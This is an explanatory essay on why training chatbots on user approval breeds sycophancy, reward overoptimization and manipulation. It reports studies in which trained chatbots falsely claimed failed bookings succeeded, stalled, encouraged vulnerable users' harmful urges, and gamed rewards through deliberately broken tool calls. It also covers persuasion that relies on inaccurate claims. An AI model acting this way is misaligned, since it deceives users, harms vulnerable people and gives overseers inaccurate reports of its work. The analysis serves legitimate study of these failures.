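Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They mainly looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, because one can rarely tell from a transcript whether it did. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential,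 compared with under 1% of those about software.

The study applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, the share was also above average where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs.

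The difference seems to depend on whether the users had realised what had happened. Most of those with false beliefs still held them. Regret was often one of the signs used to identify the other two kinds of distortion, so the low ratings in those cases partly follow from the definition. Still, the pattern suggests that users' approval reflects their interests better once they know the outcome.

This evidence is observational, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A high rating might also reflect a lasting wish to hand over decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and doing so isn't always a mistake. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible lasting improvement in well-being.

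The people who rate conversations are also an unusual sample. Suppose that of every 1,000 conversations, 900 are about everyday tasks and 100 are about personal troubles. If users rate 1% of the everyday conversations and 10% of the personal ones, that produces nine everyday ratings and ten personal ones, so a tenth of the conversations supplies more than half of the feedback. The mix can also change over time. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they raise the possibility that better models may have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, which left personal conversations over-represented.

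A reward model can favor different replies from these raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, drafted 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. Selecting from more drafts barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for them, but it did not filter them out either.

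### Approval that the conversation created

Some users who had come to believe in a conspiracy thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Their approval was sincere, but it rested on beliefs that the conversation had helped to create. The experiment on quarrels has a milder version of this problem, because participants rated the chatbot after it had changed how right they thought they were.

It isn't obvious whether the user's preferences from before or after the conversation should count. Using only the earlier ones would treat every change of mind as harm, even one that followed from a good argument, while using only the later ones would let the chatbot influence the standard by which users judge it. The second account of interests suggests a compromise: ask whether the user would still approve if she knew how the chatbot had changed her mind. She might accept being persuaded by a fact about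 her sister, but object if she learned that the developer's software had picked the advice because people in her position tend to agree with it. A system can also learn to steer users toward such changes of mind, but the problem arises even if it hasn't.

### Kind replies with hidden errors

A user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack can tell if the answer is kind, but usually can't tell if it is correct. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), answers from most models describe the idea as a hoax, but an answer from a warmer model may describe coughing as "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

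In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real conversations with chatbots, produced warmer versions that were meant to keep the same content, and trained five models on them. The training set was small, with 3,667 pairs of messages from 1,617 conversations, according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

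They then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points in the abstract. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. The training therefore added the most errors for users who were sad or mistaken, who may need accurate information most.

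Other explanations don't fit as well. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point drop to a 3-point rise. Shorter replies explained little of the effect. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same in all but one case, so a developer who looked only at those would probably miss the problem. In the preprint, merely instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

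None of this training used feedback from users. Rewarding agreement would produce the same errors only if users also reward warmth, and the evidence for that is weaker. In one of their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the replies. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on willingness to return, but people did respond to whether the chatbot took their side. So the training experiments show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but not that training a system on agreement would make it warm in this way.

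### Users who notice

Some users dislike flattery and can spot it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for terms related to flattery and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users noticed that every reply began with stock praise. Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those of another chatbot, or asked the same question in different ways and saw the answer change. One user described proposing deliberately weak startup ideas and said the chatbot supported them all.

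Many of these users lost trust in the chatbot, and some changed its instructions to get blunter answers. Noshin and colleagues estimate from word lists that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern. Because they searched for people talking about flattery, the figure is weak evidence of how many users notice it. Most of the methods also require the user to know the answer already or make the effort to check.

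Users who notice a chatbot's flattery and dislike it give a learning system a useful signal if they complain, but if they just leave, they drop out of the data. The system then keeps learning from people who either did not notice the flattery or did not mind it.

Other users, dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, often sought out the chatbot's affirmation, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it entirely may be a mistake. Someone who is alone and upset may need comfort that evening, and may know this better than an annotator does. But in the same discussions, some people with anxiety complained that an agreeable chatbot made it worse.

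Noshin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which flattery lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in one measure, trust in the chatbot's integrity. Taking the user's side raised this trust when the wording was neutral, but a human-like tone cancelled most of the gain. The smaller gain in trust didn't protect people's judgement, because the replies affected how right they felt whatever the tone.

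*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy. It identifies five main approaches, such as giving the model a description of the user or asking it "Are you sure?" None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. A model that changes its explanation after a user mentions her doctorate may be flattering her, or it may be adapting to what she knows. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling such results "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have asked people how the replies come across.

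Cheng and colleagues partly answer this criticism, since they asked people in their experiments about quality, trust and objectivity. But counts of how often a model agrees with users, including their own figures for the 11 models, can't show how well a user's agreement indicates the user's interests. That depends on whether users recognise the flattery and withhold their agreement.

### When agreement is informative

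A user's agreement is most informative when she can check the result before responding. If she can see whether a program runs or the right song plays, she will rarely say "yes" to a bad reply, so the likelihood ratio is high. But her agreement is evidence only about what she has checked. A program can run and still have a security flaw that she wouldn't recognise.

A user's agreement is also informative when her reaction is what matters. Someone who asks for a shorter, less formal version of an invitation can tell whether she likes the new one without knowing any further facts. Her approval may still be a poor guide to how the guests will react.

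In other cases, it helps to know what she thought beforehand. If she meant to ring today and agrees to wait only after the chatbot tells her that her sister is at work until Friday, what she already believed can't explain her "yes". But the chatbot could have persuaded her with a falsehood, so the system would also need a way to check the claim.

Advice on a quarrel usually meets none of these conditions when the user first replies. If she reported on Monday that she and her sister had made up, that would be better evidence than her first reply, and collecting feedback later is one remedy developers can try. Even then, developers couldn't tell from the log how things would have gone if she had rung her sister straight away.

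## Why can rewarding agreement harder leave users worse off?

Maximising agreement could harm users even if they said "yes" more often to replies that helped them. That pattern would come from ordinary replies, and it may not hold for the replies that training favours, which have the highest reward and are unusual almost by definition.

### A reward that is right on average

In an invented example, every reply that a chatbot might draft has a quality $Q$ and an agreeableness $A$. They are independent standard normal variables, so each averages zero and about two-thirds of drafts lie within one unit of that. The user's reward is $R = Q + A$. What the reply is really worth to her is

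$$V = Q - \tfrac{1}{2}A^2.$$

A reply slightly more agreeable than usual is worth only a little less to her, but a fawning reply with $A = 2$ is worth two points less, and so is a hostile one with $A = -2$. Across random drafts, the correlation between $R$ and $V$ is 0.58. A developer who could compare the reward with the true value would probably be pleased with the reward.

Now let the software draft $n$ replies and send the one with the highest reward. Quality and agreeableness contribute equally to the reward, so a draft with reward $r$ has, on average, a quality of $r/2$ and an agreeableness of $r/2$. Individual drafts scatter around those averages with variance ½, which gives an average value of

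$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R = r] = \frac{r}{2} - \frac{r^2}{8} - \frac{1}{4}.$$

The reward of the best draft is $\sqrt{2}\,Z_n$, where $Z_n$ is the largest of $n$ standard normal draws. A random draft is worth −½ on average, so selection changes the true value by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z_n]}{\sqrt 2} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z_n^2] - 1}{4}.$$

| Drafts | Average reward | Quality gained | Added cost of agreeableness | Change in true value |
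|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.14 | +0.59 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.43 | +0.66 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.69 | +0.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.41 | −0.12 |

Each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality and half a point of agreeableness. The added quality is always worth half a point, but the added agreeableness does more harm the more agreeable the reply already is. The two balance at $A = 1$, which corresponds to a reward of 2, and any further gain in reward makes the reply worse. Users do best with ten drafts here. Somewhere between 500 and 1,000 drafts, the selected draft becomes worse for them than a random one. The average reward rises throughout the table, so a developer who tracks only the reward would see what looks like steady progress.

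Whether selecting from more drafts eventually lowers the true value depends on how the harm from agreeableness grows. If agreeableness were harmless, so that $V = Q$, selecting from 1,000 drafts would raise the true value by 2.29, and more drafts would always help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that whether optimising a measure eventually becomes useless for the true goal or harmful to it depends on the tail of the gap between the two, meaning how often very large errors occur. A good average correlation is therefore little reassurance, because it mostly reflects the small errors.

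### Goodhart's law in conversation

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original remark, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was narrower. He observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens, and a chatbot that learns from agreement could run into all of them:

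- *Regressional*: selecting for the measure also selects for noise in it. A reply that drew ten yeses out of ten probably met some users in a good mood, so it will do less well from now on.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary replies, the warmer ones may also be more helpful, but a reply that consists entirely of praise helps nobody.
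- *Causal*: the developer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. In old logs, "yes" may have followed good explanations. If the chatbot learns to end every message with "Does that make sense?", it will collect more yeses without explaining anything better.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other goals exploits the measure. A shop could have its staff thank the chatbot whenever it recommends the shop's products.

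Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure has it. It is also the easiest to allow for. In the version of the example where agreeableness is harmless, a developer who knew how much of the variation in reward came from agreeableness could correct for it by halving the expected gain. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. The table shows a mild version of this, in which the results for two and four drafts give no sign of the loss at 1,000.

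### How far can a system push a reward?

To compare schemes, researchers need a measure of how hard each one optimises. The common choice is the KL divergence from the starting model, the same quantity that the KL penalty uses. For best-of-n selection it is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to 0.64 for four drafts, 1.40 for ten and 5.91 for 1,000. For years researchers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, although a close one if the model rarely drafts the same reply twice. The bound can also be far off. If a model has only two possible replies, equally likely, and the reward always favours one of them, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many drafts the software requests. A chatbot that used to agree and disagree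 equally often and now always agrees has therefore moved by only 0.69.

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human and called its scores the "gold" reward. Its choices between pairs of replies served as training data for smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised a GPT-3-type model against the small reward models and recorded what happened to the gold reward. It rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

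$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each curve (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The quality-and-agreeableness example has roughly the same shape, with a gain that grows with the selected reward and a cost that grows with its square.

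Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so a small deployment with a few hundred ratings may select mostly for noise. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

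Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall and extended it to new methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

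The least settled part was the role of the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training may use up, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

This relationship has been proved for a simplified model and tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, where it explains 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and that going further risks over-optimisation. Increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

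All these curves measure how far a learned reward departs from the ratings it should predict. Gao and colleagues say that the curves do not capture a second gap, between the ratings and what people want. The example with $Q$ and $A$ contains only that second gap. Its reward is exactly what the user gives, so there is no prediction error, and more ratings would not move the peak.

### When does optimisation increase agreement with false beliefs?

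Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions for sycophancy in particular. A user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that she thinks it does. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a reply $y$ endorses her mistake and 0 if it corrects it. As in the exact solution for RLHF given earlier, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. The probability that the chatbot endorses the mistake then changes by

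$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of endorsement before training, $m_1$ is the average of $w$ among the starting model's endorsing replies, and $m_0$ is the average among its corrections. Training raises the probability of endorsement exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the model endorses the mistake 30% of the time and every endorsement scores half a point more than every correction. With $\beta = 1$ the rate rises to 41%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 98%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting model rarely endorses the mistake, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero, but this holds only for mild optimisation. A model that starts at 1% rises to 1.6% with $\beta = 1$ and to 60% with $\beta = 0.1$.

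Under weak optimisation, agreement grows if endorsing replies have the higher average reward. Strong optimisation depends more on the few highest scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose endorsements always score 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in twenty, which scores 3. With $\beta = 1$ endorsement increases, but with the stronger optimisation of $\beta = 0.5$ it decreases, because the rare high-scoring corrections get more weight. Rare, very high-scoring flattery would have the opposite effect, so a test under mild optimisation doesn't show what happens under strong optimisation.

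The reward in turn comes from people's choices. If the Bradley–Terry model describes those choices correctly, the average reward for endorsements minus the average for corrections equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an endorsement to a correction. Endorsements can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten endorsements win 60% of their comparisons with corrections and the rest win 1%, endorsements win 54% overall, but their average reward is slightly lower. Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of this result for cases where the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, which requires the annotators' bias to exceed a bound on the error.

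They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since someone with a false belief will tend to prefer replies that share it. They did not test this, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that learns from its own users' agreement, because the same person always writes the prompts and judges the replies.

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate, and publicly available reward models scored them. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, to a separate model. Generating more drafts increased sycophancy on those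 prompts but reduced it on the rest. This supports the predicted direction, but it also means that optimisation reduced sycophancy on most prompts. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the two sets of replies may have differed in tone as well as content, and the reward models may have responded to the tone.

The correction they propose subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, with

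$$\lambda = \max\!\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the muscle example the penalty is half a point, which returns endorsement to its original 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced, among all policies that endorse the mistake no more often than the starting model. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires software that reliably detects agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Knowing that is feasible for muscle and fat but rarely for a quarrel between sisters. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, the researchers suggest a single one for all false-belief prompts, but they did not train a model with it.

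### Does the result apply to small schemes?

The condition for amplification concerns the reward and the starting model, and it makes no reference to the number of weights that training changes. For best-of-n selection, which changes none, Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in endorsement:

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the model's drafts that score no higher than the reply in question. If half of a chatbot's drafts endorse a mistake and the scoring model always ranks them above the corrections, two drafts are enough to raise endorsement from 50% to 75%, and four raise it to 94%. The two-reply bandit described earlier drifted towards agreement for the same basic reason.

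For small updates to the weights, the result gives the direction of the first step, but the formula treats every prompt separately. In a real network, an update after one conversation also affects other conversations, so the change may spread further than the theory implies. The theorems don't cover chatbots that store past exchanges in the prompt, because their software selects examples rather than reweighting replies by their reward.

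The claim that a lightweight scheme is safer because it optimises less is therefore partly right. In the example with $Q$ and $A$, where the reward is right on average, using four or twenty drafts leaves users better off than a random reply, and the damage comes only with more drafts than most developers could afford. Where the reward favours the wrong replies from the start, using few drafts reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it.

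Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change to the system can alter its behaviour substantially even when the KL divergence is low. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar amount of optimisation, so a low divergence for one method doesn't show that it is safer than the other.

Divergence also adds up across the replies in a conversation, so picking the best of four drafts on each of ten turns can produce a total of 6.4, more than picking the best of 1,000 drafts for a single reply. Ten mildly agreeable replies differ from one extreme reply, but a user who reads ten in a row may end up just as misled.

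### Small steps that add up

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change over many updates. Suppose a developer picks the better of two drafts, trains the chatbot to write such replies by itself, and then repeats the procedure with the new version. If the training works perfectly, the second round picks the better of two replies that were each already the better of two, which is the same as best-of-4. Ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, even though each round compares only two drafts. With the numbers from the table, the first round improves the true value by 0.40, the gain peaks in the third round, and after the tenth, users are 0.12 worse off than at the start.

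Something close to this works in practice. *BOND* (2024) describes training a model to imitate its own best-of-n selection, then repeating the process from the resulting model. With two or four drafts per round, the reward kept rising over repeated rounds, while the reward from a single round with a fixed number of drafts soon levelled off. At a given KL divergence, the repeated version reached the same reward as a single round with many drafts.

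One ordinary reason for developers to move from selection to training is speed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice system in which best-of-n selection was too slow for live conversation. The developers took the lowest-scoring turns from real dialogues, had the model draft alternatives, and trained it with DPO to prefer the best of these to the worst. The next round of selection can then start from the trained model, which already has that preference in its weights.

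Collecting fresh feedback between rounds reduces one risk, over-optimisation of the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds in a controlled benchmark and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, with some ways of initialising the policy in each round, it often failed to recover from over-optimisation in early rounds.

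If the feedback is the user's agreement, new data make the system better at predicting agreement. In the example, the reward already predicts agreement perfectly, so ten rounds with fresh ratings would end at the same loss of 0.12.

### Users who adapt

So far, the users have always reacted in the same way. In practice, they learn what to expect from a chatbot, which can change what their agreement means. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant covers such cases. They illustrate it with a developer who chooses windmill sites by measured wind speed, even though the windmills themselves slow the wind.

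A chatbot that has learned to agree could affect its users in a similar way. Suppose they begin like the users in the earlier example who could check the result, saying "yes" to 80% of helpful replies and 10% of unhelpful ones. After some months of pleasant and mostly adequate answers, they check less carefully and say "yes" to 40% of the unhelpful ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2. If half of all replies help, the extra approval of unhelpful replies raises the developer's approval rate from 45% to 60%, but lowers the chance that an approved reply helped from 89% to 67%.

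Users may also change how they ask. A user who notices that the chatbot goes along with her may start to include her opinion in every question, which makes it easier to agree with her. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the agreeable chatbot, which is consistent with such a loop, but they did not observe any later conversations. Users can also adapt in ways that help the developer. Those who have caught the chatbot flattering them may become harder to please and say "yes" only after checking.

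A system that updates continually is more exposed to this loop than one that a developer trains only once. Each update uses reactions that earlier updates helped shape, and a scheme cheap enough to run daily may go through hundreds of these rounds a year.

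## Can a system learn to manipulate the people who reward it?

A reply can earn approval by hiding a failure from the user, or by encouraging something she will regret only after rating the reply. Training that reinforces whatever earned approval will also reinforce these replies if the model ever produces them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on the ratings of simulated users.

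### Four kinds of conversation

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they updated the model's weights with KTO (a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely), then used the new version for the next batch, until the reward stopped rising. The four settings had a total of 128,000 different openings.

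| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user has a strong urge, for instance to drink or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the user wants a trip booked, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, stall, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: the user hesitates over trying something harmful, such as smoking | Whatever the chatbot says after the user has tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
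| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved almost faultlessly except in some of the advice conversations. KTO can learn only from replies the model happens to write, and it doesn't search for harmful ones. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results.

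### The booking that failed

In the booking setting, the chatbot calls a tool that returns an error, but the user sees only the reply. She tends to give a thumbs-down if the reply mentions an error, and is pleased if it claims that the flight is booked, because that message looks just like one that follows a real booking. Her approval therefore doesn't show whether she has a flight, and she will find out only after she has rated the conversation.

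In training, the model learned three ways to avoid a thumbs-down when a booking failed. It claimed that the booking had gone through, acted as if it had never called the booking tool (for example, by asking for more details), or questioned the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). A user who then decides to stay home never finds out that the booking failed.

### Two users in a hundred

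At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is implausible for therapy conversations, since many people struggling with alcohol would rather hear the truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into two groups. One group had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

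Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite answers to two conversation openings that differed only in how they described the user's character. The model also learned to target vulnerable users when the openings did not call anyone gullible.

This follows from what the training maximises, which is the average reward over all situations $x$:

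$$\sum_x P(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs. It affects how much that situation adds to the total, but not which reply earns the most in it. If the conversation reveals what kind of user is writing, the policy can treat a minority of users differently from the majority, so the majority's preferences don't determine which reply the minority gets.

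Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable and prefer encouragement, while the other 980 prefer cautious advice. Each user gives +1 to the kind of reply they prefer and −1 to the other kind. Giving everyone cautious advice earns 980 − 20 = 960 points, and encouraging everyone earns −960. Giving cautious advice to the 980 and encouragement to the vulnerable 20 earns the full 1,000, so a system that maximises reward ends up doing this.

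The argument depends on a cue that reliably identifies vulnerable users. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected reward only if more than half of the users who show the cue are vulnerable, so the cue has to be over 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. The simulated backgrounds made the two groups easy to distinguish. Cues in real conversations are noisier, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has more evidence.

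Standard tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran published sycophancy and toxicity tests on the trained models, and the scores were often close to those from before training. For the therapy model with 2% vulnerable users, there was no difference. General test questions rarely contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Mixing safety data into the training or filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but left the harm in place or made it subtler in others.

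### How much does a simulation prove?

The users were language models following the researchers' prompts, and the chatbots were small models that are now old. The advice setting is the most artificial because users who took the harmful step had a good experience by design, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which might allow more elaborate manipulation, but training became unstable and harm did not increase noticeably. The experiments show how training on exploitable ratings affects a chatbot, but they don't measure how many real users give such ratings.

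Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users is enough. They expect one to exist because some people reward validation, some rate a reply before its consequences appear, hardly anyone sees everything a chatbot does, and a few may encourage harm on purpose. A trial with real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful, since it would mean deploying a chatbot that might learn to encourage drug use. Williams and colleagues instead cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

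This reply works best for the booking case, which requires only that the user can't see what the software did, as is true of almost everyone. It is weaker for therapy talk, because a small minority of users is enough only if the model can identify them.

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses the therapy, advice and political settings. Safety training reduced harmful behaviour in some cases and increased it in others, depending on how the setting was designed. A language model again acted as the judge, so the results don't settle what would happen with real users.

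Companies that train on live use have reported a milder problem, reward hacking. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a coding model whose developers at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model could therefore avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, much as the booking chatbot stalled by asking for details. When Han and colleagues heavily weighted hearts from Meta's users, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because affectionate farewells had often drawn hearts.

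Meta has been cautious with such signals elsewhere. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it optimised its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, partly because users' signals were noisy. Meta used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples, and Nie and colleagues call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

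These reports don't show whether a model trained on real ratings would single out vulnerable users, and no one seems to have tested this directly yet. There is some evidence, though, that real people's ratings would do little to discourage manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

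Counting manipulative sentences is also not enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Jiang and colleagues note in their review of the field that a stronger tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably go with more success. Williams and colleagues mainly measured the tendency, because their users were simulated.

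### Agreement won by persuasion

A chatbot can also win agreement by changing the user's mind, which doesn't require a hidden failure or a vulnerable user. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues selected drafts for their predicted effect on opinion, which made open-source models more persuasive but less accurate.

Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. So the loss of accuracy came from selecting replies for their predicted effect. Selection had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding about 0.6 points of persuasion on average, possibly because their draft replies were too similar to leave much choice.

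Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than any other feature they examined, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. A prompt that told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points, with fewer than six claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate.

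Newer models can persuade people without special training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, prompted commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with facts, and compared them with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, had researched the issues for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

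The advantage disappeared when the AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words per message, compared with their 54. The limits cut its average number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

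Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If listeners don't notice falsehoods, they can't withhold agreement because of them, so rewarding a system for agreement doesn't push it towards accuracy.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A reward collected at the end of a conversation therefore measures agreement at about its highest point.

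Persuasion can change what people do, including for a good cause. In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

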